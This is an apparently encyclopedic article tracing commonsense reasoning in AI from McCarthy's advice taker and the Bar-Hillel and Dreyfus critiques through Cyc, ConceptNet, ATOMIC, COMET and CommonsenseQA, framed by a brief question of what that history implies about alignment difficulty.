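# Commonsense reasoning in AI: how a problem thought to need hand-built knowledge yielded to large language models, and what that says about alignment

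## What commonsense reasoning is and why it was thought hard

Commonsense reasoning means using commonsense knowledge, the facts about everyday objects, events and people that nearly everyone knows, to draw ordinary conclusions about new situations. If someone carries a cup of coffee into the next room, the coffee is now in the next room. If Anna hides a present in a cupboard while Ben is out, Ben does not know where it is. Nobody has to look up such conclusions, and hardly anybody would bother to write them down.

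For most of the history of artificial intelligence (AI), researchers considered commonsense reasoning one of the hardest abilities to give a machine. Many held that machines would lack it until people wrote the knowledge down for them or gave them bodies. Large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text, then passed most of the tests researchers had designed to show that machines lacked common sense, though they still miss some easy questions. That history now matters to an argument about AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Some researchers are confident that alignment is fundamentally hard, much as their predecessors were confident about common sense. Whether the comparison is fair depends largely on which of several different claims those predecessors made.

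Even an easy inference can depend on a lot of knowledge. In *Commonsense Reasoning*, Davis (1990) uses a passage from Beatrix Potter's *The Tale of Benjamin Bunny* in which Peter eats nothing, says he would like to go home, and soon drops half the onions. A five-year-old follows this easily, but has to know that the dropped onions are now on the ground and the other half are not, and that someone who will not eat and wants to go home is probably unhappy. Davis finds notions of quantity, space, time, physics, goals, plans and speech in these three short clauses.

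The onions on the ground are a matter of physical common sense, which covers how things move, fit, break, heat up and spill. This reasoning mostly doesn't use numbers. People know that a higher flame heats a kettle faster, and a driver at the top of a cliff takes the winding road down without calculating what would happen if the car went over the edge. Peter's wish to go home belongs to social common sense, which covers what people know, believe, want and intend. Davis explains why social common sense needs different methods. If John is in Sacramento, then he is in the capital of California, since these are the same place. But John can know he is in Sacramento without knowing he is in the capital, if he thinks the capital is Los Angeles.

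People see, talk and use common sense automatically, so these abilities look simple to them, while chess and mathematics look hard. *AI growing up* gives this as the reason the field has judged its own progress poorly.

### Telling a machine what everyone knows

In *Programs with Common Sense* (1960), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, described a proposed program called the advice taker. He had presented it at a symposium in Teddington, England, which he and Minsky date to November 1958. The advice taker would keep its knowledge as sentences in formal logic, and a user would improve its behaviour by telling it more. McCarthy's definition of common sense followed from this design. He said a program has common sense if it deduces for itself "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it is told and what it already knows.

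His example was a trip to the airport. The traveller sits at a desk at home, the car is also at home, and both home and airport are in the same county. McCarthy wrote these facts down as premises, together with a rule for the relation "at":

at(x, y), at(y, z) → at(x, z)

If the desk is at home and home is in the county, then the desk is in the county. Under further premises, a person can walk between places within the home and, if at the car, drive between places within the county. The program was to start from sixteen premises in all, including that the traveller wants to be at the airport, and deduce that walking leads to the car, that driving leads from there to the airport, and that the two together lead to the goal. Its last deduction would be an instruction to walk from the desk to the car, which it would then carry out.

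McCarthy's declared aim was a machine that learns from experience, but he held that before a program can learn something, "it must first be capable of being told it". He had considered having a machine try out arbitrary behaviours instead, for instance in "nerve nets", networks of simple artificial neurons. He thought that interesting behaviours were far too rare among the possible ones, and that a small, sensible change in behaviour would not correspond to any simple change in the network. Learning would come later, and perhaps the machine could be told how to do it.

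### How many facts?

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel worked on machine translation and came to think its main goal was an illusion. He argued this in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), using a short story about Little John, who looks for his toy box and finally finds it. It includes the sentence "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where children play, and a translator into most languages has to choose. Any reader immediately chooses the playpen, because toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. Bar-Hillel asserted that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same.

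In 1949 Warren Weaver, whose memorandum started much of the research on machine translation, had suggested that a machine could determine a word's meaning by looking at enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel called this a fallacy. He argued that the surrounding words settle the meaning for an intelligent reader because the reader knows about the world, and that a computer has no such knowledge.

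Colleagues answered that one could give the machine the knowledge. Bar-Hillel replied that it would then need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, an idea he dismissed as "utterly chimerical". He argued that what people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them, and he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do so in the same circumstances.

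McCarthy had used nearly the same observation to support his own approach. Nobody remembers a separate fact for every pair of places they can drive between. For n places, that would take n(n − 1)/2 facts, or 4,950 for a hundred places. McCarthy saw this as the reason to give a machine general rules and let it deduce the rest.

Marvin Minsky, who had planned the advice taker with John McCarthy, estimated how much knowledge a machine would need. In *What Computers Can't Do*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1972) quotes his figures of about a hundred thousand pieces of knowledge for reasonable behaviour in ordinary situations, a million for a very great intelligence, and ten times as many for anyone still unconvinced. Dreyfus was a critic of Minsky's programme, but he granted that a finite store of facts, with rules for combining them, can yield new facts indefinitely. Bar-Hillel's argument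 that the facts needed are infinite therefore showed at most that the machines of the day could not manage the task. Dreyfus complained that Bar-Hillel had left it unclear whether good machine translation was impractical or impossible.

### Which facts matter?

Bar-Hillel had a better objection, which he had already made to McCarthy in person at Teddington. Even a machine that held millions of facts would have to find the few that bear on getting to the airport. It might matter that a taxi is cheaper, that the flight leaves in ten minutes, or that the traveller could cancel. Bar-Hillel did not think any program could sort all facts into the relevant and the irrelevant for any given problem. He said this was 10^10 orders of magnitude harder than getting a machine to find proofs in elementary logic, though he presumably had not calculated the figure.

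McCarthy conceded that practical problems would need a much more complex model, but he thought the small example already contained the conceptual difficulties, and that anyone who solved them there could easily add the complexity. The two men disagreed, in effect, about how much we can learn about a method for a million premises from one that works on sixteen.

In 1969 McCarthy and Hayes posed the frame problem, a tidier form of the relevance problem that arises within logic. *The Frame Problem Today* (1986) defines it as the problem of avoiding having to state what does not change when an action occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with a red object that someone paints blue and then moves to the garden. Given one rule about painting and one about moving, a program cannot deduce that the object in the garden is blue, because neither rule excludes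 the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. One can add a rule for each property that each action leaves unchanged, but a hundred actions and a hundred properties would require almost ten thousand rules. Researchers wanted a general default that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic does not allow such defaults, because adding new information never cancels an old conclusion. Logicians have more or less solved this narrow problem with other formalisms, but philosophers still argue over the wider problem of how a robot that takes a cup from a cupboard could work out that the spoon in the cup has also moved, without checking everything else it believes.

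Dreyfus thought that a machine of this type could never finish searching for relevant facts. To know which facts matter, it must recognise the situation it is in. To recognise the situation by rule, it must pick out the relevant features, but which features are relevant depends on a wider situation. He observed that even knowing the sizes of boxes and pens does not settle the meaning of Bar-Hillel's sentence if somebody whispers it in a James Bond film. A situation is also not a physical state that one could describe to the computer. A man can be at home while standing in the backyard, and he can stand inside a house he owns without being at home, because his furniture has not arrived.

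Dreyfus argued that people escape the regress because they are always already in a situation, which their bodies, needs and upbringing have organised for them. A related idea is now called grounding, the connection between words and the things, perceptions or actions they stand for. Dreyfus concluded that a digital computer working from separate, explicit facts could not, even in principle, directly reproduce adult behaviour in everyday matters. In a table of intelligent activities, he put translating natural language in the last column, which lists "None" as the kind of program that could do it.

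Still, he saw no reason in principle why an artificial agent with a body should be impossible, if its components were sufficiently like those of a human being. He also allowed that a computer might start out like a child and develop intelligence by learning, though he thought this question could not be answered with the psychology and computing of 1972. He was not hopeful, because he suspected that learning requires the same human capacities as mature intelligence.

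Over the next fifteen years, the pessimists had little reason to reconsider. Companies and laboratories built expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules of thumb, usually a few hundred to several thousand. These programs could do well in a narrow field but failed abruptly outside it. Mallery (1988), in *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, concluded that fairly simple programs could capture expertise, while common sense remained "practically inscrutable".

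Around the same time, Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" for problems that a machine could solve only if it had general intelligence. Researchers commonly put translation and the choice between senses of a word on the list. The term was modeled on "NP-complete", which in the theory of computation describes a family of problems so closely linked that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all. The analogy is loose, because NP-completeness is proved for exactly defined problems, and nobody had an exact definition of understanding a story about a toy box. But the label encouraged the use of proxy tests, narrow tasks that people use as evidence of a broader ability. A small task can serve as a proxy test for common sense if solving it requires all of common sense. Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles that became the best known test of machine common sense, depend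 on that assumption.

### What a language model is

Language models, which eventually passed such tests, came from an approach that McCarthy had considered and set aside. A language model is a network of artificial neurons that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, usually a word or part of a word. It has a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the model receives passages of text and predicts what comes next or, in some designs, a hidden word. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct words more probable. This repeats across more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

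Nobody enters facts about toy boxes and playpens during pretraining. But the people who wrote the text knew such facts, and their knowledge affects which words follow which, so a model that picks up some of it will predict better. In this respect pretraining is closer to Weaver's idea of looking at the neighbouring words than to McCarthy's idea of telling the machine what it needs to know. Experiments can then test Bar-Hillel's reply to Weaver by measuring how much knowledge of the world a program can get from text alone.

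Developers can fine-tune a pretrained model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task or behaviour. For a test of common sense, the examples might be several thousand multiple-choice questions with the right answers marked. A high score after fine-tuning is a little hard to interpret, because the model may have learned some accidental habit of the people who wrote the questions. A zero-shot test avoids much of this problem because the model gets no examples of the task, either in training or in the prompt (the text a user gives it). Sometimes a model answers wrongly even though it has the knowledge a question calls for, and rewording the prompt is enough to get the right answer. This is called an elicitation failure, to distinguish it from ignorance.

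Scale means the size of a model, the amount of its training data and the amount of computation used to train it. Developers have generally increased all three together.

### Impossible, possible only one way, or slow

The people who called common sense hard were making at least three kinds of claim, often in the same breath.

An impossibility claim is the claim that no machine of some kind could ever have the ability. Two years after his paper about the pen, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that the quality of fully autonomous translation, even of scientific texts, "will never approach that of qualified human translators". A single machine that translates as well as they do would prove him wrong.

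A method-necessity claim is weaker, since it allows that a machine could have the ability, but only through one method. An example is McCarthy's principle that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it. Refuting such a claim requires a machine that acquired the ability another way. Decades of failure with the favoured method do not refute it, because a method can be necessary without being sufficient.

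Another kind of claim is simply that success will take a very long time or enormous effort. Dreyfus (1998), in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, recalled that Minsky had once thought roughly a hundred thousand facts would be enough, and a generation later considered AI the hardest problem science had ever taken on. This kind of claim is the safest to make, because hardly anything can count against it unless it comes with a date. A problem that took sixty years was also hard by most standards, even if progress was fast in the last few.

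Bar-Hillel's 1960 paper shows how easily the kinds can be confused. He wrote that no "imaginable" program could handle the pen sentence, but elsewhere he said only that fully automatic, high-quality translation would not come in the "foreseeable future". Readers who remember the first claim will think that events refuted him, though they may think he was roughly right for half a century if they remember the second.

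McCarthy's plan at least made the next step clear, and in the 1980s a project called Cyc set out to take it by writing the facts down.

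## Cyc: writing common sense down by hand

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. The name comes from "encyclopedia", but he and his team set out to write down, in a formal language, what encyclopedia writers assume every reader already knows, such as that an object can't be in two places at once.

### Why people had to enter it

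Before Cyc, Lenat had worked on machine learning. His program AM started with about a hundred simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb, and searched for interesting new concepts. Its successor, Eurisko, ran for several thousand hours in half a dozen fields. Both programs produced surprises and then stalled. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) blamed how little the programs knew at the start, because a learner can only make sense of something new by relating it to something it already knows. They thought expert systems had the same problem, so that a program for diagnosing skin diseases, for example, might decide that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots had measles.

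Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed a programme in three stages. People would first enter a large store of general knowledge by hand. They said explicitly that a machine could not get through this stage by learning. Hand entry goes at a fairly constant rate, while learning speeds up the more a machine already knows, so at some point it would become faster to let the machine learn by reading. Once it had read everything people know, it would have to do its own research.

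This is a claim that writing the knowledge by hand was necessary, although in their conclusion they wrote only that hand-crafting was still the fastest way "in the 80's". They listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the vain hopes of researchers who wanted an elegant solution, an approach that developers of large language models later more or less tried.

### The forecasts

In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) planned to encode one article of each of about 400 kinds, and then the rest of a one-volume desk encyclopedia with some 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long. At a paragraph per person per day, this would take about 150 person-years, spread over roughly a decade. At the time, each new article required dozens of new commonsense concepts, but they guessed that after a few thousand articles they would need only one new concept for every ten added. They wrote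 that it would be time to rethink the entire project if the first 400 articles were not within reach after a few years.

Two years later, Lenat and Feigenbaum forecast that a knowledge base of under a million frames (records of single concepts, with labelled slots for their properties) would significantly improve performance. They expected building the knowledge base to take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. After a second decade of learning by reading, they expected the system to have human-level breadth and depth of knowledge. They even saw "suggestive evidence" that the programme could be finished before 2000.

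The figure of a million came from very rough arithmetic. Thirty thousand articles at 30 frames each make 900,000. Minsky assumed that a person stores four long-term memories an hour for the 200,000 hours before adulthood, which makes 800,000. Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that other methods gave much larger numbers and that the way to find out was to build the system. About five years into the project, *Cyc: toward programs with common sense* gave the intended size as on the order of 100 million axioms. The job seems to have grown, though the two targets are not directly comparable because one frame can hold many axioms.

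### From a sentence to an inference

Cyc's staff looked at ordinary sentences to find out what readers take for granted. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Readers take "its" to refer to the horse, but if "head" is changed to "roof", they take it to refer to the barn. The staff would note that horses have heads and barns have roofs, and then generalise each fact as far as it stayed true by default. For instance, animals have heads, and anything with a head has only one, though hydras are an exception.

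Good generalisations saved a lot of work, as McCarthy had expected. It would have taken around a hundred million separate rules to distinguish each of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing from every other. Cyc's staff instead wrote a single rule, under which two biological categories share no members unless one is a subcategory of the other.

But it was hard to know where to stop. Lenat and colleagues considered two sentences, one saying that Napoleon died on St. Helena and the other that Wellington was saddened. A reader infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard about his death. To explain why he would have heard, the team needed rules about fame, rivalry and communication between European countries. To explain why anyone would have passed the news along, they ended up entering a tree of human goals that included curiosity and self-aggrandisement.

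Cyc began with frames, but by the late 1980s its assertions were in CycL, a logical language in which one statement can be about another. That allows it to express what one person believes about another's hopes. An assertion that people love their children looks like this in standard logical notation:

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

Lenat and Marcus ask whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. They use six rules to answer. One is that for any x and y, if x is a person and x is a parent of y, then x loves y.

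1. A daughter is one's child, and people love their children, so the person loves the daughter.
2. Someone who sees an event knows who is acting and what they are doing, so the person knows that the daughter is walking.
3. The description of the situation rules out any earlier event in which she walked, and a first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. Finding out that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy, so the person is happy.
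5. People smile when something makes them happy, so the person is smiling.

The program proves this result by contradiction. It adds the assumption that the person is not smiling, combines statements until two of them contradict each other, and rejects the assumption. The chain of steps then serves as an explanation of the result.

Each step follows logically, but the rules are only usually true. Some parents, for example, do not love their children. This matters more as arguments get longer, and Cyc often produced arguments of a hundred steps. If each step had an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all hundred were right would be about 37%. Cyc therefore collects arguments for and against each possible answer and prefers the more specific arguments. In Lenat and Marcus's example, most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but most residents of Vitoria speak Basque. If Fred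 is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, Cyc prefers the argument that he speaks Basque.

The staff divided Cyc's assertions into microtheories, contexts that must each be internally consistent but can contradict one another. A question about the names of Jedi has several answers in the Star Wars context and none in the real-world context. The assertions in a context also share assumptions, so statements about 2023 don't each have to give the year. When a new assertion contradicted an old one, a software tool alerted the person entering it, who could then work out in which context each was true.

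Bar-Hillel had doubted that any program could pick out the relevant facts from millions, and Cyc's history partly supports him. A general theorem prover, which can in principle work with any assertion in the language, was hopelessly slow. Lenat's team added specialised reasoning modules, each fast at one type of problem, such as chains of locations or balancing chemical equations. Cyc had 20 of these modules in 1989 and over 1,100 by 2023. When it was too slow in a new application, the team asked human experts what shortcuts they used, and often wrote another module. Lenat disclosed that the general prover had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. About ten years before the 2023 paper, the team quietly switched off this "attractive but useless nuisance". Cyc could find relevant facts fast enough to be useful, largely because people had also written down how to look for them.

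### Forty years of entries

In November 1995, after the project's original decade had ended, Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that a hundred person-years of work had produced about 100,000 concepts and a million handcrafted axioms. *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) put the total at 15 million rules. By 2023, Lenat and Marcus counted tens of millions of assertions and 2,000 person-years. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, gives approximately 30 million assertions and a cost of $200 million. The project had taken ten times the labour that Lenat and Feigenbaum had forecast and four times the money, before adjusting for inflation, and it had still not reached the stage of learning by reading.

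The project found customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system meant to find candidates for clinical studies at the Cleveland Clinic. A doctor could type a request for patients who had bacteria after a pericardial window, a type of heart surgery, and get back names with the reasoning behind each choice. Goldman Sachs used Cyc for monitoring, and researchers reported applications in web search, question answering and intelligence analysis. Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, thought the customers must be reasonably satisfied, since they had paid the bills for 30 years. But he found it hard to say what their satisfaction meant without knowing how they used the system.

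Davis reported that other AI researchers mostly regarded Cyc as "a very elaborate failure", and that this view was common even among specialists in representing knowledge. Almost nobody outside the project used Cyc. When researchers needed facts about the world, they went to Wikipedia, to the dictionary-like database WordNet or to ConceptNet, a collection of simpler commonsense statements.

### Why it did not add up to common sense

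Nobody can say how much of common sense Cyc covers. Davis presumed that nearly all of its assertions were true because people wrote them by hand. The number missing matters more, but measuring it would require a list of everything that common sense includes. In *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Davis and Marcus complained that the project had published no systematic evaluation and few examples of commonsense inferences. The team also seemed to have "silently abandoned" the original 400 articles. Davis and Marcus allowed that this may have been wise, but it removed the only measure Lenat had offered. Lenat and Marcus later conceded that Cyc's knowledge was often not deep and broad enough.

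Outsiders who tried Cyc had trouble with it. Davis and Marcus quote a 2010 evaluation of the version available to researchers. That version had over 20,000 microtheories, nested up to fifty levels deep in places, and some were almost empty. Entering knowledge also took skill, and when Cycorp, the company Lenat founded to continue the work, tried larger teams, total productivity generally fell.

Language was probably the worst obstacle, because the second stage of Lenat's plan depended on it. Turning CycL into passable English is fairly easy, and the team did it with templates. Turning English into CycL requires a program to resolve every ambiguity in the text, such as which "pen" a sentence means or whose head is wet. Lenat had expected stored common sense to make this possible. Cyc made some progress, but it never read well enough on its own to take over from the people typing in knowledge.

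According to Davis and Marcus, nobody, including Cyc's developers, had come close to building a satisfactory commonsense reasoner. Of the five obstacles they named, one was that researchers barely understood some of the subject matter, such as everyday ideas about biology and social institutions. Another was that ordinary situations turn out to have a complicated logical structure. In *The Godfather*, the film producer Woltz finds his horse's severed head in his bed, and viewers grasp that Hagen, who arranged it, foresaw that Woltz would realise why Hagen had done it. Researchers didn't know how to represent some aspects of such reasoning in a form a computer could use. They also had no general way to combine the many kinds of reasoning that give likely but uncertain conclusions.

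Another obstacle is that rare cases are collectively common. A robot waiter should not pour wine into a glass with a dead cockroach in it, but few texts will mention this and the situation will seldom arise. Programs therefore improve quickly on the common cases, then more and more slowly. The last obstacle is choosing how general to make a rule. Sticking a pin into a carrot leaves a hole, but sticking one into water does not, so it is not obvious how broadly to state a rule about sharp objects.

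Davis and Marcus also described a problem of incentives. A little common sense is not very useful, so a project like Cyc may have to be mostly complete before it brings much benefit.

How general to make a rule is mainly a problem for people who have to write rules. Davis and Marcus anticipated this reply and answered that a program reasoning from examples still needs suitable features for comparing them. That is true, but a neural network can develop these features during training, so nobody has to choose them. The cockroach example is a better objection to learning from text because it concerns what the text contains. Davis and Marcus also had some evidence from translation software. In June 2015, Google Translate chose the right German verb for "working" both for an electrician and for a telephone. When they put a few more words between the noun and the verb, it used the verb for functioning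 with the electrician and the verb for labouring with the telephone. This was fair evidence against the translation software of 2015, which relied heavily on nearby words, but weaker evidence about what a program could learn from text in principle.

### The case for keeping the logic

Marcus had criticised Cyc's secrecy in 2015, but he and Lenat defended what it could do in a paper dated 31 July 2023, a month before Lenat died. They argued that language models produce plausible text that isn't reliably correct. For example, ChatGPT had first answered that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. They listed sixteen capabilities that a trustworthy AI should have, including explanation, deduction and revising a conclusion when new information arrives.

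Their best argument is that Cyc can list every rule behind a conclusion and where each rule came from, so a person can check the conclusion or find the faulty premise. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, researchers had statistical links, many of them spurious, between patients' mutations and diseases. Cyc searched for a causal chain that could explain each link. One chain led in about ten steps from a mutation to early osteoporosis, and a step in it implied that the patient would have slightly raised vitamin D, which the researchers could look up. A language model could give the right answer without supplying such a record.

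Lenat and Marcus were less convincing when they argued that text leaves out the most basic common sense. Hardly anyone writes that people believe cats can breathe, but people do write about cats that drown, pant or suffocate, and a model can learn the unstated fact from such sentences during pretraining.

They proposed combining the two kinds of system. Cyc could check a language model's statements, or generate billions of commonsense truths to train it on. The language model could translate English into CycL, which would remove the bottleneck that had held up Lenat's second stage. In the one trial they reported, GPT-3 translated a question asking whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The result amazed the Cyc team at first glance, but it had the date touching the object and left out "you". They still thought that repairing such output might take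 less work than translating from scratch. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so its mistakes are weak evidence of what a current model would do.

Later work has kept explicit reasoning, though not necessarily Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) agrees that language models are brittle and starts from Lenat and Marcus's list of requirements. But it notes that Cyc is proprietary and complex, and suggests that its being closed may be why few AI researchers adopted Cyc's approach.

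## ConceptNet, ATOMIC and COMET: from knowledge graphs to language models

Other researchers kept Cyc's plan of writing down common sense but dropped the formal logic. They built knowledge graphs, which store each fact as two items joined by a named relation, as in "knife, used for, cutting". Anyone who can finish a simple sentence can contribute to one.

### Facts in loose phrases

The best known of these graphs, ConceptNet, grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a project that collected everyday facts from volunteers. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a version with over 21 million entries and 36 relations. In its notation, the fact that a dog has a tail is (dog, HasA, tail). Other entries record that a wheel is part of a car and that people use cars for driving.

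The items are ordinary words and phrases, which can be ambiguous. For example, the metal lead and the verb "lead" share an item, while Cyc's staff would have had to separate them. Speer and colleagues saw this as an advantage, since ordinary text is ambiguous too and a program can easily match it to the graph. But (dog, HasA, tail) doesn't specify whether every dog has a tail or only one does, so a program can't safely deduce much from it.

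The total also makes ConceptNet look richer in common sense than it is. About 18 million of the entries come from Wiktionary, an online dictionary. In *COMET-ATOMIC 2020*, Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) examined the 3.4 million English entries in a later version and found that 90% concerned categories or word meanings, such as synonyms. They considered only 172,000 worth including in their own graph.

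ConceptNet mostly covers objects. ATOMIC, which Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) built, covers events and the people in them. They collected 24,313 phrases for common events from stories, books and lists of idioms, and replaced the people with "PersonX" and "PersonY". Then they paid online workers to answer questions about each event, such as what PersonX needed to do beforehand or how others would feel afterwards. The answers became 877,108 "if this happens, then" entries under nine relations. One of them is:

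(PersonX pays PersonY a compliment, oReact, PersonY will feel flattered)

The label "oReact" stands for the reaction of others. Under other relations, workers wrote that PersonX wanted to be nice, that PersonY will smile, and that PersonX is a caring person. These conclusions are likely but not certain. Other workers checked a sample of the entries and accepted 86.2% of them.

Sap and colleagues asked people because they thought, as Lenat and Marcus later did, that text leaves out too much common sense. Ratings that Hwang and colleagues gathered for several graphs seemed to support this. Raters accepted about 88% of the entries in ATOMIC and in the commonsense part of ConceptNet, but only 41.7% of those in TransOMCS, a graph of 18 million entries that a program had extracted from websites. But the poor quality of TransOMCS was weak evidence about language models, because the program could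 collect only what sentences state, and pretraining does not have that limit.

Hwang and colleagues built ATOMIC 2020, a graph with 1.33 million entries and 23 relations. It adds the uses of objects (a popcorn bucket can hold popcorn, or serve as a hat at a costume party) and obstacles to plans, such as an allergy that stops someone adopting a cat. Raters accepted 91.3% of its entries. Even so, its makers did not think people could ever write down enough commonsense knowledge. They wanted the graph mainly as training material for language models.

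### A model that completes the graph

Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, had shown how such training could work.

1. They started with a pretrained language model, the first of OpenAI's GPT series.
2. They wrote out each entry of a graph as a string of words. An example from ConceptNet is "take a nap", "causes", "have energy".
3. They gave the model the first two parts and adjusted its parameters to make the third part more probable. They did this with 710,000 entries from ATOMIC and, for a separate model, 100,000 from ConceptNet.
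4. They then gave the model a phrase and a relation for which it had seen no entry, and it wrote the ending itself.

Step 3 is ordinary next-word prediction, except that only the ending counts. The training minimises

L = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the words of the ending, here "have energy". The more probable the model makes each correct word, given all the words before it, the smaller L becomes.

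People judged 77.5% of COMET's completions for new ATOMIC events plausible, compared with 86.2% of those written by human workers. They judged 91.7% of its ConceptNet completions plausible. Over half of the ConceptNet completions were absent from the training data, though some only shortened a training entry. For instance, COMET produced "doctor, capable of, save life" after training on "doctor, capable of, save person life". It also made plain mistakes, such as giving "to be mean" as the reason someone would spoil another person rotten.

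Some of COMET's knowledge must have come from pretraining. The only training entry about mangoes was that they are used for salsa, yet COMET generated the statement that a mango is a fruit. An identical network without pretraining output that a mango is a spice, a reasonable guess from the salsa entry alone. On automatic measures of quality, a pretrained model trained on a tenth of the ATOMIC entries did about as well as a model without pretraining that was trained on all of them.

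Hwang and colleagues had GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, complete entries from ATOMIC 2020 without any training on the graph. Raters accepted 36.6% of its answers, and 72.5% after it was fine-tuned on the graph. None of the test phrases began a training entry, so whatever the model had learned about them came mostly from pretraining. Hwang and colleagues suggested that COMET's training might be less a way of learning facts than of learning an "interface" to facts the model already contained. If so, many of the model's errors before fine-tuning were elicitation failures.

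They still concluded that good explicit knowledge, such as a knowledge graph, remained valuable even alongside extremely large models. A fine-tuned model with about 400 million parameters reached 84.5%, while GPT-3, with over 400 times as many, reached 73.0% after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Their conclusion was fair in 2020, but if the graph mainly teaches a model how to answer, some other kind of training could presumably teach the same thing.

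### The model writes the graph

A year later, members of the same research group had GPT-3 write the graph. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 numbered lists of ten events, drawn from a hundred written by people, and had it continue each list. This produced 165,000 events. For each event, a smaller version of GPT-3 wrote ten inferences under each of seven relations involving causes and effects. In a typical entry, someone can't sing a song because they can't remember the lyrics.

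The result was 6.5 million entries of uneven quality. In one, a person who can't find his shirt wears a shirt as a result. So the researchers had people judge 10,000 entries and used most of these judgements to train a second model, the critic, to predict which entries people would reject. Making the critic stricter produced a smaller, more accurate graph. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on several versions of the graph, as in COMET, and had people rate its completions.

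| Graph | Entries | Entries people accepted | Completions people accepted, after training on the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written (part of ATOMIC 2020) | 0.6 million | 86.8% | 81.5% |
| GPT-3, no critic | 6.5 million | 78.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-3, lenient critic | 4.4 million | 91.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-3, strict critic | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 87.5% |

After filtering by the strict critic, the machine-written graph was four times the size of the human-written one and nearly ten points more accurate. The comparison covers only seven relations, and it slightly favors the machine because the critic filtered only the machine's entries. West and colleagues estimated that GPT-3's entries were also much cheaper, at a tenth of a cent each compared with about 6 cents for human-written ones. By Liu's figures, an assertion in Cyc cost nearly $7, though a logical assertion contains more information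 than a loose phrase.

This counts against Lenat and Feigenbaum's claim that hand entry had to come before learning by reading. GPT-3 had learned mostly from web text, and people supplied only a set of examples and 10,000 verdicts of right or wrong by hand. GPT-3 could write common sense down after it had learned a good deal of it.

### Does a graph still help?

Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) built a test called CommonsenseQA from ConceptNet, and many researchers used it to find out whether adding a graph improves a language model. Each worker saw one item from the graph, such as "river", and three others with the same relation to it, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". The worker then wrote three questions, each with a different one of the three as its only correct answer. For "bridge", one worker asked where you can stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet.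 The worker also added two more wrong answers to each question, one from ConceptNet and one of their own.

The test has 12,247 questions with five options each, so guessing gives 20%. The best model Talmor and colleagues tried, Google's BERT-large, scored 55.9% after fine-tuning. People scored 88.9% when five workers' answers were combined.

Early attempts to add the graph to language models brought small gains. In *KagNet*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019) used a program to find chains of up to three ConceptNet entries linking words in the question to words in each answer, and trained a network to weigh the chains. On their own split of the questions, this raised accuracy from 55.8% to 57.2% for BERT-large and from 53.3% to 56.2% for a smaller version of BERT. They also argued that readers could inspect the chains to see what the answer depended on.

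Better language models made much more difference. By 2021, T5 had scored 78.1% on the leaderboard and UnifiedQA 79.1%, both without a graph. That year, *Human Parity on CommonsenseQA* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) reported the first score above the human one. Its system added a ConceptNet entry, dictionary definitions and similar training questions to each question, and took a vote among 39 models. It scored 89.4%, while the best single model scored 86.1%. The paper measured the effect of each addition on a separate set of practice questions, where scores run higher. Three models scored between 82.1% and 84.6% on these with no outside help, and ConceptNet alone added 2.1 to 3.1 points.

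Even these few points may overstate what the graph contributed. Four of the five options in a typical question come from ConceptNet, and the fifth, which a worker made up, is always wrong. A program with access to ConceptNet can therefore sometimes find a wrong answer by checking which option has no matching entry. Xu and colleagues discuss a question about which treat your dog will enjoy. ConceptNet lists a bone, affection, lots of attention and being petted among the things dogs desire, but not salad, the fifth option. They explain that the graph rules out salad because dogs do not desire it. It seems at least as likely that salad has no entry because a worker made it up for this question.

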